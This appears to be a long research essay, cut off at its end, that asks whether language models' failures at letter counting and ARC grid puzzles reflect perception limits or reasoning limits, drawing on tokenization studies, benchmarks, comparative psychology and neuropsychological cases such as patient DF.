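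The test is good but not conclusive. ChatGPT also spelled the single token correctly when the user asked for it "letter-by-letter", so it must have learned something about the spelling. It couldn't reverse the token, perhaps because training text contains many spellings and few reversals. GPT-3.5 did reverse "riedenheit" after a user gave it seven detailed steps, beginning with thinking of longer words that contain it. But GPT-3.5 uses a different tokenizer, so it may not have received the fragment as one token. This evidence all comes from a few people trying prompts, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

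### Why spelling is hard to learn

The tokenizer loses no information. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes the decoding function that turns a model's tokens back into text. But the model doesn't receive that function, so it can use the letters in a token only as far as it has learned spellings from its training text.

*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) explains why language models learn spelling so slowly from text. Writers seldom mention which letters a word contains, because their readers can see them, so text that connects a token with its letters is scarce. Cosma and colleagues say that a word's context contains almost no information about its characters. That can't be literally true, since context helps to predict the word and the word determines its letters.

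They tested this on small models with invented vocabularies, in which every longer token was a random string of four, six or eight letters. The models learned 19 tasks. Seven of them rearranged whole words, and twelve required knowledge of letters, such as removing every r from a sentence or writing it backwards. None involved counting. The researchers also built a version with a small extra module that let each token draw on its own letters. For tokens of four letters, they recorded how many training steps passed before the models began to succeed at the letter tasks:

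| Model size (parameters) | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens, with letters | 16,384 tokens | 16,384 tokens, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | over 750,000 | 77,000 | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

The smallest model with access to letters started learning the skill about as early as a plain model 15 times its size. The plain models learned it late and suddenly, and those with larger vocabularies learned it later.

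Cosma and colleagues explain the suddenness with percolation theory. They treat every token and every letter as a dot, and draw a line between a token and a letter once the model has learned that the token contains that letter. With few lines, the dots form small separate groups. Past a critical number of lines, most of the groups quickly join into one network. The theory predicts that this critical point grows with √(|V| × K), where |V| is the number of tokens and K the number of letters in each. When they rescaled the training curves by this quantity, the sudden rises began at the same point. They conclude that learning a token's letters is no different in principle from learning that a concept has certain properties.

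The fit supports that explanation but doesn't prove it. Cosma and colleagues counted only exactly correct outputs, which can make gradual progress look sudden, although they cite earlier work in which less strict measures shifted at the same points. The models were also tiny, and larger ones learned sooner even without the extra module. But comparing models with and without the module gives strong evidence about the cause of the delay, because the tasks stayed the same and only access to letters changed.

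Developers can also provide this evidence through the training text. *StochasTok* describes splitting the same text into tokens in different ways during training and reports that models then learn more about spelling.

### Testing the rival explanations

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested three popular explanations of counting failures: tokenization, a lack of training on characters, and a limit on how many different letters a model can keep track of. Using 500 English words, they asked models how often a given letter occurs in a word, whether the word contains a given string, how long it is, and how many different letters it has. GPT-4o scored between 82% and 92% on these tasks. Eight open models scored between 27% and 61% on counting a given letter.

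To test tokenization, Xu and Ma gave the models the word as single letters. They also tried separating the letters with dashes, spaces or commas. Neither method helped consistently, and some models did worse. Xu and Ma therefore rejected tokenization as the explanation, but the experiment shows only that the way the word is tokenized in the question isn't the sole obstacle. The models had learned to handle words mainly as longer tokens, so they may not have been able to use single letters well right away, just as someone who gains sight as an adult doesn't immediately see normally. A second fault may also have kept them from improving.

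Their evidence against the second explanation is that models could still judge whether a film review was positive when they received it letter by letter, with only a small loss of accuracy. This shows that models can combine letters into words, but counting the r's in token 101830 requires getting from a word to its letters, which the review task doesn't test. The results also weighed against the third explanation. With word length held fixed, having more different letters didn't make GPT-4o or Llama 3 less accurate, but accuracy fell once words grew beyond about ten letters.

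Asking models to reason helped most. With a chain of thought or a similar method, GPT-4o came close to 100% on all four tasks. Models with extra training in mathematics or programming were no better than ordinary ones when they answered in words. But the programming models solved the tasks when Xu and Ma asked them to write a Python program.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) asked seven models to count letters in words and find their positions, answering with only a number, and measured which properties of a word correlated with correct answers. For counting a letter, the number of tokens in the word hardly mattered (an average correlation of −0.05). The number of times the letter occurred mattered more (−0.31), as did the length of the word (−0.21). The models averaged 77% on counting, but 44% on finding the first occurrence of a letter and 32% on finding the last. For GPT-4o, the best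 predictor of mistakes about position was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of about −0.25.

Uzan and Pinter conclude that tokenization matters for some letter tasks and much less for others. Their position result is what we would expect if long tokens hide the order of their letters. Their counting result is harder to interpret, because splitting a word into four tokens still doesn't show the model its letters. A model that has learned how each token is spelled might count equally well whether a word is one token or four.

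### Teaching a model to count

Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many r's there were in each of 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. They then trained it further on another 7,790 words. On the test words its errors fell from 1,188 to 57, or about 0.7%. They also trained separate copies to count a's and m's:

| Error rate | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
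| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains, and to some extent how to count letters in general. Training on r could hardly have taught the model which tokens contain an m, so if it was really counting m's afterwards, it must already have had that information and failed to use it. That makes it odd that training on r or m made almost no difference to how well it counted a's.

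A change in guessing habits might explain both results. Most English words have no m, while a is very common. If the original model often answered 1 when the letter was absent, and training made it more likely to answer 0, its score for m would rise much more than its score for a. The published figures show only whether answers were right or wrong, so they can't rule this out. Training also doesn't always transfer so well. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count a given letter, its score on that task rose from 35% to 70%, but its score for counting different letters fell from 58% to 35%.

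### The TASE benchmark

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TASE*, compared more than 30 models with native speakers on 35,927 questions in English, Chinese and Korean. Five of the ten tasks treat words or characters as whole units, and five depend on what is inside them. These are some of the results:

| Task | People | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often an item occurs in a text | 89% | 96% | 58% |
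| Count the letters or other parts of a word or character | 98% | 75% | 49% |
| Recognize a character drawn as a grid of dots | 96% | 27% | 6% |
| Solve riddles about the form of words | 46% | 52% | 22% |
| Reorder items so that no old neighbours stay together | 93% | 32% | 0.2% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 89% | 66% | 27% |

Zhao and colleagues think the low scores on internal structure support the idea that tokenizers make models blind to it. The scores for counting parts fit this, but those for reordering don't. Reordering requires no knowledge of what is inside the items, yet it is among the tasks on which models did worst. Difficulty keeping track of several constraints at once seems a better explanation, and that would be a reasoning limit. So o3's average of 66% can't be read as a measure of how well it perceives text.

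The languages also pose different problems. In English alone, o3 scored 87% and people 91%, so much of the gap comes from Chinese and Korean. Counting the parts of a Chinese character differs from counting letters because the character's code in a text file doesn't list its parts. Even a model that received every character separately would have to remember the parts of each one.

### Unfamiliar words

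By late 2025 the leading chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on that question. Screenshots from November 2025 show ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 making mistakes on slight variations. Gemini failed when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a distracting remark in brackets. Other screenshots involve a made-up word and further misspellings. These failures show that the correct answer for "strawberry" didn't carry over to every similar question. According to the paper they were easy to find, but they were selected and don't give an error rate for those models or for the stronger ones released in 2026.

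A made-up word isn't necessarily a hard test of perception, because the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces, often common ones whose spelling the model has learned well. A model may also silently correct a misspelled word and count the letters of the usual spelling. "Riedenheit" is a better test of letter perception because it is rare but still a single token.

Writing a program doesn't always solve the problem either. *StringLLM* (2024) tested small models that answered questions about strings by writing code. Gemma-2-9b was right 14% of the time on random strings and 55% on text in various languages. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the same model scored 53% on hash codes, which are equally meaningless. Since a program can count characters without using tokens, these failures probably came from copying the string incorrectly or writing the wrong program. Further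 training raised the score on random strings to 68%.

### How well the four marks fit

The first sign of a perception limit is that failures depend on what the model has to distinguish in the input, not on how hard the inference is. Finding a letter's position fits this fairly well, because GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a longer token. Counting letters fits poorly, because accuracy fell as the number of letters to count rose but hardly changed with the number of tokens. That looks more like trouble with counting itself.

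A perception limit should also disappear when the model receives the missing information another way. Access to letters removed most of the delay for Cosma and colleagues' models, which had that access from the start of training. It didn't help when Xu and Ma suddenly gave models single letters. This test is therefore hard to apply to a trained network, which may need practice before it can use a new form of input.

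GPT-4o can reason well from testimony, since it counts letters almost perfectly once it has spelled the word out. But its testimony is unusually complete. A colour-blind person may know that ripe tomatoes are red without knowing whether the tomato in front of him is ripe. A token, however, has the same spelling every time it appears, so a model that has learned the spelling once knows it for every occurrence. The model can then answer questions about the token's letters without seeing them, but it can't do this for a token whose spelling it hasn't learned.

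This is also why letter counting doesn't show the last mark of a perception limit, that more thinking about the same input does not help. When a model spells a word out, it can recall the letters instead of perceiving them, and thinking can help with recall. The mark works only where the system can't have memorized the answer, which for letters means tokens whose spelling the model hasn't learned. With those tokens the model has a perception limit for letters, even if the person who typed them knows the letters well.

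Most of the famous mistakes involve common words, which models can usually spell. An immediate wrong answer about those words is therefore more likely to be a failure of use or a limit on reasoning in one step. Success after spelling the word out fits either explanation, because spelling also gives the model more computation. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a failure of use in open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Simple classifiers could read the correct count from the models' hidden states, mostly with over 80% accuracy, even for words that weren't in the classifiers' training data. The models' own answers, which had to be 1, 2 or 3, were close to chance.

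## The same puzzle presented in different forms

Researchers who suspect that a model reasons better than its score suggests can present the same problem in a different form. Spelling out "strawberry" letter by letter was one such change. Psychologists developed this method decades ago for comparing animals, because an animal that fails a test can't tell them whether it missed the signal or didn't want the reward.

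### Hungry rats and hungry fish

Suppose rats learn something that goldfish don't. The fish may be worse learners, or they may have been less hungry than the rats or seen the signal less clearly. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, pointed out that nobody knew how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry. He recommended varying the hunger to see whether the difference between the species remains.

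One of Bitterman's examples is about animals that stop getting food for something they have learned to do. Rats that used to get food on a random half of their runs keep going longer than rats that got it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, do the opposite. The fish that had always got food persisted longer whether experimenters kept them moderately hungry or much hungrier, so hunger probably doesn't explain why they differ from rats. Bitterman suggests testing other conditions the same way, such as how well the animals can sense the signals and how much effort the response takes.

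The method takes a lot of work because there are many such conditions and they can interact. Researchers usually try only some combinations, and they may miss the one in which the fish would have behaved like rats. They also need an effect that appears reliably in the species that is supposed to show it. For example, rats that practise a choice long after mastering it sometimes learn the reverse choice faster, but more often they don't. Bitterman therefore gave little weight to two experiments in which fish didn't learn the reverse choice faster after extra practice.

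Macphail (1985), in *Vertebrate Intelligence*, took the difficulty much further. His null hypothesis was that nonhuman vertebrates don't differ in intelligence, because any difference in performance might come from perception, motivation or some other "contextual variable". Other psychologists mostly disliked the idea. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes one who called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Even the sympathetic *Macphail (1987) Revisited* concedes that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, since nobody can guarantee that the conditions suited the species. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, complained that Macphail wanted consistent reports of animals failing, which are hard to publish.

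Someone convinced that language models reason as well as people could defend that belief in the same way, by blaming every failure on the input format. The excuse is worth taking seriously only if they also predict which change of format will remove the failure.

Testing such predictions is much easier with models than with fish, because a researcher can give the same model the same puzzle in dozens of formats, and it won't get tired or remember earlier attempts. But a new format can make a puzzle easier to think about as well as easier to read. Comparisons between species have a similar problem. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* points out that giving every species an identical task and adapting the task to each species are both problematic. An identical task may suit one species better, while an adapted one may no longer be the same test.

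### ARC puzzles

Much of the argument about models concerns the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows two to four pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell of the answer right, usually within two attempts. The grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Hu, Cy and colleagues, in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, describe some of the rules as reflection, symmetry and gravity.

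Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, give an example on a small grid. A block in the lower right corner has one yellow cell, and the position of that cell shows how far to turn the green shape in the upper left. In one pair the shape turns by 180 degrees. With 3 for green and 0 for empty, that corner of the grid changes like this:

```
before      after
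0 0 0       3 0 0
3 3 0       0 3 3
0 0 3       0 0 0
```

The turn is easy to see in colour and fairly easy in the layout above. It is much harder to see in [[0,0,0],[3,3,0],[0,0,3]] and [[3,0,0],[0,3,3],[0,0,0]], which contain the same information in a form that language models often receive.

When a grid is written as digits with a separator after each one, each cell normally has its own token. The model therefore receives every colour, unlike in the strawberry problem, where the tokens don't show individual letters. But the text makes it harder to tell which cells touch, which reduces the information the model can use. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell comes about 60 tokens after the one directly above it. Vision-language models can instead receive the grid as a picture, which keeps the layout, but they divide the picture into patches.

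### Doubling every row and column

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 366 of 400 public ARC puzzles, far more than earlier models. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Bober-Irizar (2024) sorted the puzzles by the total number of cells in their examples. Even older models did well on the smallest puzzles. Models before o3 struggled above about 512 cells, whereas o3 could handle perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,024 cells, so a model that becomes able to handle more than that can suddenly solve most of the benchmark.

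Bober-Irizar checked whether larger puzzles need more reasoning by looking at results from an earlier study in which about ten people had tried each puzzle. Their success didn't depend on grid size. The o3 model did better than the average person on small puzzles and worse on the largest ones. This is good evidence that larger puzzles don't need more reasoning from somebody who sees them as pictures. They may still need more from a system that reads them as digits, which may have to work out things that people see.

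Bober-Irizar also enlarged some puzzles by duplicating every row and column, so that each cell became a two-by-two block of the same colour. On a screen, this looks like the same picture at twice the scale. OpenAI's o1-mini had solved 39 puzzles on the first try, but it solved only 8 of their enlarged versions.

Some of this drop is chance, because o1-mini doesn't give the same answer every time. The benchmark's organizers had recorded it as solving 57 puzzles, and it solved 39 of these (68%) again. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 on another attempt without any enlargement. It solved only 8 when they were enlarged, far fewer than chance alone would explain.

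It is less clear that the fall comes from perception. Enlargement gives a model four times as many cells to read, but it also gives it four times as many to write, and one wrong cell spoils the answer. Suppose a model that knows the rule writes each cell correctly 99.5% of the time, and its slips are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then

100 cells: 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

400 cells: 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

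An output limit alone could cause a fall as steep as the one Bober-Irizar found. In several of its failures, o3 had clearly found the rule but produced a grid of the wrong size or skipped a row. Bober-Irizar accepts that o1-mini may have failed either to understand the enlarged puzzles or to write out the answers.

Further tests could separate these explanations. Letting the model choose between four finished grids would remove most of the writing it has to do. Adding irrelevant text to the original puzzle until it is as long as the enlarged one would test whether length alone causes the failures, perhaps because the model loses track of earlier examples. If the model still failed the multiple-choice version but solved the padded one, the most likely explanation would be that it couldn't read the enlarged grids.

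An earlier experiment by Bober-Irizar's group avoids the problem with output length, because changing the puzzle's format doesn't make the answer longer. The researchers let LLaMA and GPT-4 attempt each puzzle written out row by row and also column by column, which raised their scores by up to 100%. Columns are much easier to follow when their cells are next to each other in the text. But some of the gain may come from having two chances at each puzzle, and Bober-Irizar expects the gain to be smaller in models that reason at length.

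### Describing each picture first

Wang and colleagues tried to improve a model's perception without making the reasoning easier. A vision-language model first describes each image without seeing the others. A model then receives all the images with their descriptions and solves the puzzle. Since the rule of an ARC puzzle appears only when the solver compares images, no single description should reveal it.

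They used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of line drawings and has to decide which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows which combinations of objects make a board light up and asks whether a new combination will light it, won't, or can't be predicted. The solver was GPT-4o for the first two sets and LLaVA-1.5 for ACRE. These are the percentages of correct answers:

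| Puzzles (stronger model) | Solver alone | With its own descriptions | With the stronger model's descriptions | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (o1) | 8.05 | 20.13 | 31.54 | 52.03 |
| Mini-ARC (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8.05 | 20.13 | 32.89 | 34.22 |
| Bongard-LOGO (o1) | 62 | 73 | 80 | 78 |
| ACRE (GPT-4o) | 22 | 34.5 | 82.5 | 93 |

The most striking result is on ACRE, where LLaVA-1.5 closed 85% of the gap between itself and GPT-4o when it was given GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures. LLaVA-1.5 was a weak model even when Wang and colleagues tested it, but it must have been able to do most of the reasoning once it had those descriptions.

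The gains from a model's own descriptions are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute them solely to better perception, but GPT-4o had the same pictures with and without the descriptions. Like a chain of thought, a written description gives a model extra steps, which can also help it use what it has already perceived. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the descriptions without the pictures, it scored 70% on Bongard-LOGO and 32% on ACRE, nearly as high as with both. That rules out the combination of pictures and text as the main cause, but the extra steps could still explain the gain. A fairer comparison would ask GPT-4o to describe all the pictures at length in one go before answering.

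LLaVA-1.5's improvement on ACRE when given its own descriptions may mean even less. If the score counts single questions, guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%, close to the 34.5% it reached.

### Whether the descriptions do some of the reasoning

A description can help with the reasoning even if it doesn't reveal the rule. Finding the rule of an ARC puzzle largely means deciding which features matter, and writing a description also requires choosing what to mention. The Mini-ARC prompt called for the shapes and positions of objects and "any additional patterns", and it gave the purpose as helping other models discover the rules. A strong describer's output may therefore help by selecting the relevant features as well as by reporting what is in the puzzle.

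The one sample description that Wang and colleagues print contains little help of this kind. It splits the green shape into a pair of cells and a separate "isolated" cell, and places the pair one row too high. A solver would have trouble recognizing a rotated shape from that. The sample also refers to cells with "value 3", and in the prompt, 0 means background. This suggests that the describer received the grid as digits, at least for Mini-ARC, and not only as a picture. If so, part of what they call visual perception in Mini-ARC was grouping digits into shapes.

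The o1 results may also partly reflect differences in reasoning. On Mini-ARC, o1 alone scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o did with o1's descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that o1 may have seen Mini-ARC in training, since it did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 there but worse than Claude on the main ARC benchmark. That may be right, but o1 was built to reason at length, so better reasoning could explain part of the gap. The experiment changed which model described the puzzles but not which model solved them, and directly comparing the two contributions would require changing each.

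### Counting the errors

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and recorded the first error in each. They distinguished misperceiving the examples, inferring the wrong rule, misperceiving the test image and misapplying the rule. The following table groups the two kinds of misperception as perception errors and the other two types as reasoning errors. The first number in each cell is for the solver alone and the second is for the solver with descriptions.

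| | Sample | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 50 | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 | 6 → 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 100 | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 | 62 → 73 |
| ACRE, own descriptions | 50 | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 | 12 → 18 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 50 | 32 → 0 | 6 → 9 | 12 → 41 |

When the solver worked alone, 103 of its 120 errors began with perception. The researchers recorded only the earliest mistake, so a model that misread a grid and would also have inferred the wrong rule was counted only as misperceiving. Perfect perception might therefore have fixed fewer than 103 puzzles.

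With descriptions of the Mini-ARC puzzles, GPT-4o made 15 fewer perception errors but solved only 7 more puzzles, because reasoning errors rose by 8. On Bongard-LOGO, wrong rules alone rose from 5 to 12. Some of the extra errors may come from the descriptions themselves, since Wang and colleagues note that they give the solver more information to sort through. But the main reason is probably that many failed attempts contained both a perception error and a reasoning error, and the descriptions removed only the perception error.

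With descriptions, the first mistake was a perception error on 24 of the 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, and GPT-4o solved only 13 of the other 26. If the 24 were otherwise similar to the 26, perfect perception would have raised its score to about 50%, still leaving a serious reasoning limit on these puzzles. The same calculation for ACRE supports the paper's thesis more strongly, because LLaVA-1.5 solved 41 of 50 puzzles when GPT-4o had removed all the perception errors.

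Deciding what counts as a perception error is also difficult. In the paper's example, the model wrongly reports that the green cells in the output are where they were in the input. Wang and colleagues count this as misperceiving the output. Another reader could call it a reasoning error, because the model was comparing two images, which is how a solver finds the rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the errors involves some subjectivity. Defining the boundary between the two kinds of error before reading the answers would help, and it is also the reply to the argument that every reasoning failure is a perception failure.

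These results come from fairly old models, GPT-4o from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023. Wang and colleagues left o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the error counts because they didn't have those models' full reasoning. The study makes a good case that a score on a reasoning benchmark can depend heavily on perception, but its percentages don't describe the models of late 2026.

### Nine ways to write one grid

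In *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) tested perception more directly. They took a grid from each of five puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original benchmark, and asked models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only to describe it, not to find the puzzle's rule. They presented each grid in four text formats and five image sizes. Each description started at 100 points and lost points for every feature the model missed, misplaced or invented, so a very bad one could score below zero.

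JSON, a standard way of writing nested lists with brackets and commas, had the highest average, 86. Text written column by column averaged 78, and the standard 16-pixel image averaged 43, even though its coloured cells were labelled with their coordinates.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. When the text was written row by row, the model put a green dot in column Q when it was in column P. When the text was written column by column, it got the columns right but put some dots one row too high. The grid, model and question were the same, but the direction of the error changed with the direction of the text. Losing count along a line of characters would explain this much better than poor reasoning about the puzzle.

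Images caused other mistakes, such as describing a single cell as a two-by-two square. Wen and colleagues think this happens when cells don't line up with the model's patches, and they recommend about one and a half patches per cell. Their evidence for that number is weak, because five puzzles are too few to choose between neighbouring image sizes when scores vary so much between runs. They ran the recommended size twice, and the score went from −33 to 45 on one puzzle and from 90 to 50 on another.

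They also tested, on a single puzzle, whether better perception leads to better answers. The model wrote instructions for solving the puzzle and then followed them. The median answer had about 42% of its cells right with the picture alone, and about 69% when rows, columns and JSON were added. An ARC answer counts only if every cell is right, so this improvement doesn't necessarily mean more solved puzzles.

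One of Wen and colleagues' five puzzles shows why good perception may not be enough. It contains L-shaped "guns" that fire beams of light, which change colour when they bounce off coloured mirrors. With two of the text formats, the model could describe the grid perfectly. Wen and colleagues still class the puzzle as hard because the solver has to come up with the idea of light and reflection. They didn't report whether the model solved it, but a failure after a perfect description would be good evidence of a reasoning limit.

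### A network built for pictures

Hu and colleagues treated ARC as a problem of turning one picture into another. They trained a small, 18-million-parameter vision network on ARC puzzles alone, with no language, then briefly trained it further on each new puzzle's own examples. It solved 54.5% of the original benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Combining it with a second kind of vision network raised the score to 60.4%, about the same as the reported human average of 60.2%. The ARC leaderboard at the time listed GPT-5 at 44.0% and a reasoning version of Grok 4 at 66.7%.

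Much of the network's success came from assumptions that suit pictures. A plain version scored 26.8%. Encoding positions in two dimensions instead of one raised this to 43.0%, and using larger patches and shifting the grids during training raised it to 48.3%. Training on grids at random scales added the last 6.2 points. This last gain gives some support to the perceptual reading of Bober-Irizar's enlarged puzzles, since it suggests that a transformer has to learn to treat a shape and its enlarged copy as the same thing.

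But the title *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* claims more than the experiment can show about perception and reasoning. The network has no separate stage that finds the rule, so the changes that helped it recognize shapes may also have helped it infer how those shapes change. For example, a network that represents positions in two dimensions can more easily learn rules about reflection and gravity. On ARC-AGI-2, the combined networks solved only 11.1% of the puzzles. Their main training used only puzzles from the original benchmark, although they also trained briefly on each new puzzle's examples. The low score suggests that assumptions suited to pictures aren't enough for a small network to solve most puzzles with harder rules.

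### Whether the format is an excuse

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that models handle ARC puzzles well and that perception causes many of their remaining failures. In his view, the puzzles they get wrong are typically very large or hard for people too. He expected perception to matter even more in ARC-AGI-3, which consists of video games, because a player has to process a long series of frames.

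The usual reply is that a general intelligence should cope with any format. Bober-Irizar thinks it reasonable to expect this of an artificial general intelligence, while mentioning a comparison between giving a language model a two-dimensional puzzle as text and asking people to reason in four dimensions. A person given an ARC puzzle as a list of digits could redraw it as a coloured grid on squared paper.

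I think both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. A failure to read the grid counts like any other failure when the question is whether a system can do what people can do, but it is very little evidence about whether the system can find abstract rules. People go wrong when they use a low score to answer the second question. The squared paper example suggests a better test, which is to give the model tools for redrawing the puzzle and see whether it uses them without being told to.

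### Two scores for one model

Scores on all three versions of ARC have risen quickly. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For ARC-AGI-2, Wang and colleagues cite 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 45.1% for Gemini 3 Pro with extended thinking. Both models date from late 2025, so current systems can probably score much higher.

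The change on ARC-AGI-3 was the most abrupt. People can solve all of its games, but the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that sends a model each frame of the game, keeps some record of what has happened and carries out the model's moves. The foundation's Standard harness, which gave 62.7%, doesn't depend on which company made the model, so the foundation uses it to compare models. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, which here means the information from earlier in the game that is still included in the model's input.

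Astra regained nearly all the points it lost with the Standard harness when it was tested with the other harness on the same day, with no new training. So the 62.7% must measure how well the model does with the information the Standard harness gives it, rather than the best reasoning it is capable of. A score on ARC grids presented in one text format is limited in much the same way.

The gap doesn't show that the missing points were perception failures, though. Managing context can affect which earlier frames a model still has, but it can also preserve the model's notes about what each button does and its half-finished plans. A player can see a blue door correctly and still forget that it needs a key. The higher score could therefore reflect better input, better memory or more reasoning carried over between moves. The 99.9% score also doesn't prove that the model reasons nearly perfectly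 by itself, because the harness may be doing work that a human player does mentally. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

Researchers could also use Bitterman's method here by keeping the Standard harness and adding one feature at a time, first more of the old frames, then the model's own notes, then its earlier reasoning. If the old frames alone recovered most of the points, the model had mainly lacked input. If the model also needed its notes or earlier reasoning, the Standard harness had been limiting its memory or reasoning, and sharper perception of each frame would have helped little.

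## Supplying better perception or better reasoning from outside

Researchers can test what a model lacks by giving it more of one ability and counting the errors that disappear. Neuropsychologists have long used the reverse method, studying people who have lost an ability through brain damage to find out what they can still do.

### Patient DF

In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged a 34-year-old woman's brain and left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to identify things by their shape. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reviews two decades of tests on this patient, known as DF. She sees colours and textures fairly well, but she can't tell a square block from an oblong one with the same surface area. When researchers ask her to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, she does no better than chance. Yet when she reaches for the block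 to pick it up, her hand opens to suit its width before she touches it.

Her wrong answers about width don't come from an output limit, because she controls her fingers well enough to answer. With her eyes closed, she can use them to show how wide 5 centimetres is as accurately as other people can.

People with optic ataxia have roughly the opposite problem. They can describe what they see but reach for it inaccurately, usually because of damage to the parietal lobe. Bálint, who named the condition, had a patient who missed objects only when reaching with his right arm. *Optic ataxia as a model to investigate the role of the posterior parietal cortex in visually guided action* explains that the left arm's accuracy showed the patient's brain had located the objects. He could also touch parts of his own body with his right hand, so the arm itself worked.

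DF has lost the ability to judge shapes but can still grasp objects, while patients with optic ataxia can judge shapes but can't reach properly. Together they form a double dissociation. DF's case alone would be weaker evidence for two separate abilities, because a single ability could explain it. Suppose seeing were one ability, and judging shapes required 70% of it while grasping required 40%. Someone with 50% left would behave like DF, but no amount of damage would produce a person who judges well and grasps badly. Goodale and Milner proposed in 1992 that the brain has two visual pathways, one for perceiving objects and one for controlling actions.

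DF isn't an exact complement to patients with optic ataxia. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, report that she reaches poorly for targets at the edge of her vision. She also has some parietal damage and is slightly worse than other people at posting a card through a slot. Whitwell and colleagues reply that a dissociation can be convincing even when a patient does both tasks badly, as long as one is far worse than the other.

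The tasks also differ in more than one way. *Sharing the World* describes an experiment in which DF could judge which of two dots was nearer her finger but had trouble judging which was nearer a cross. Both tasks are judgements, so her trouble may lie partly in relating objects to each other instead of to her own hand. Tests of perception and reasoning in language models have the same weakness when the tasks also differ in length or answer format.

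### Two kinds of damage to one network

Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has two separate parts. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged copies of an artificial network that had learned to read words. Some damaged copies read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "truth", and others did the reverse, although no part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired the reading of abstract words, and damage to another mostly impaired the reading of concrete ones, but random damage to either set could produce either result.

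A researcher with many damaged copies could therefore pick one of each and present them as evidence for two modules. Neuropsychologists run a similar risk when they look for patients with unusual combinations of symptoms. Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation can't be a general method for discovering modules. He still thinks that patient data can rule out theories, and that even a single dissociation is informative if a whole class of models can't reproduce it.

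This objection is weaker against the functional distinction between perceiving and reasoning, because that distinction doesn't require separate parts, as the example of the accounts clerk showed. Researchers can also avoid selecting convenient cases by trying both kinds of help on the same model and reporting every result.

### PARA

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, developed a method of this kind called PARA, short for Perception and Reasoning Attribution. They collect the questions about pictures that a model gets wrong and then try two repairs:

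1. To improve perception, a stronger model describes the picture in detail without seeing the question. The model under test answers the question again, once from the description alone and once from the description and the picture together. The repair succeeds if either answer is right.
2. To improve reasoning, the model under test writes its own description without seeing the question. The stronger model then answers from that description. The repair succeeds if the answer is right and the stronger model can also answer the question from the original picture.

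Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the stronger models, and success with either was enough. If F is the set of errors, P the errors that better perception repairs and R the errors that better reasoning repairs, then

perceptual headroom = |P| / |F|

reasoning headroom = |R| / |F|

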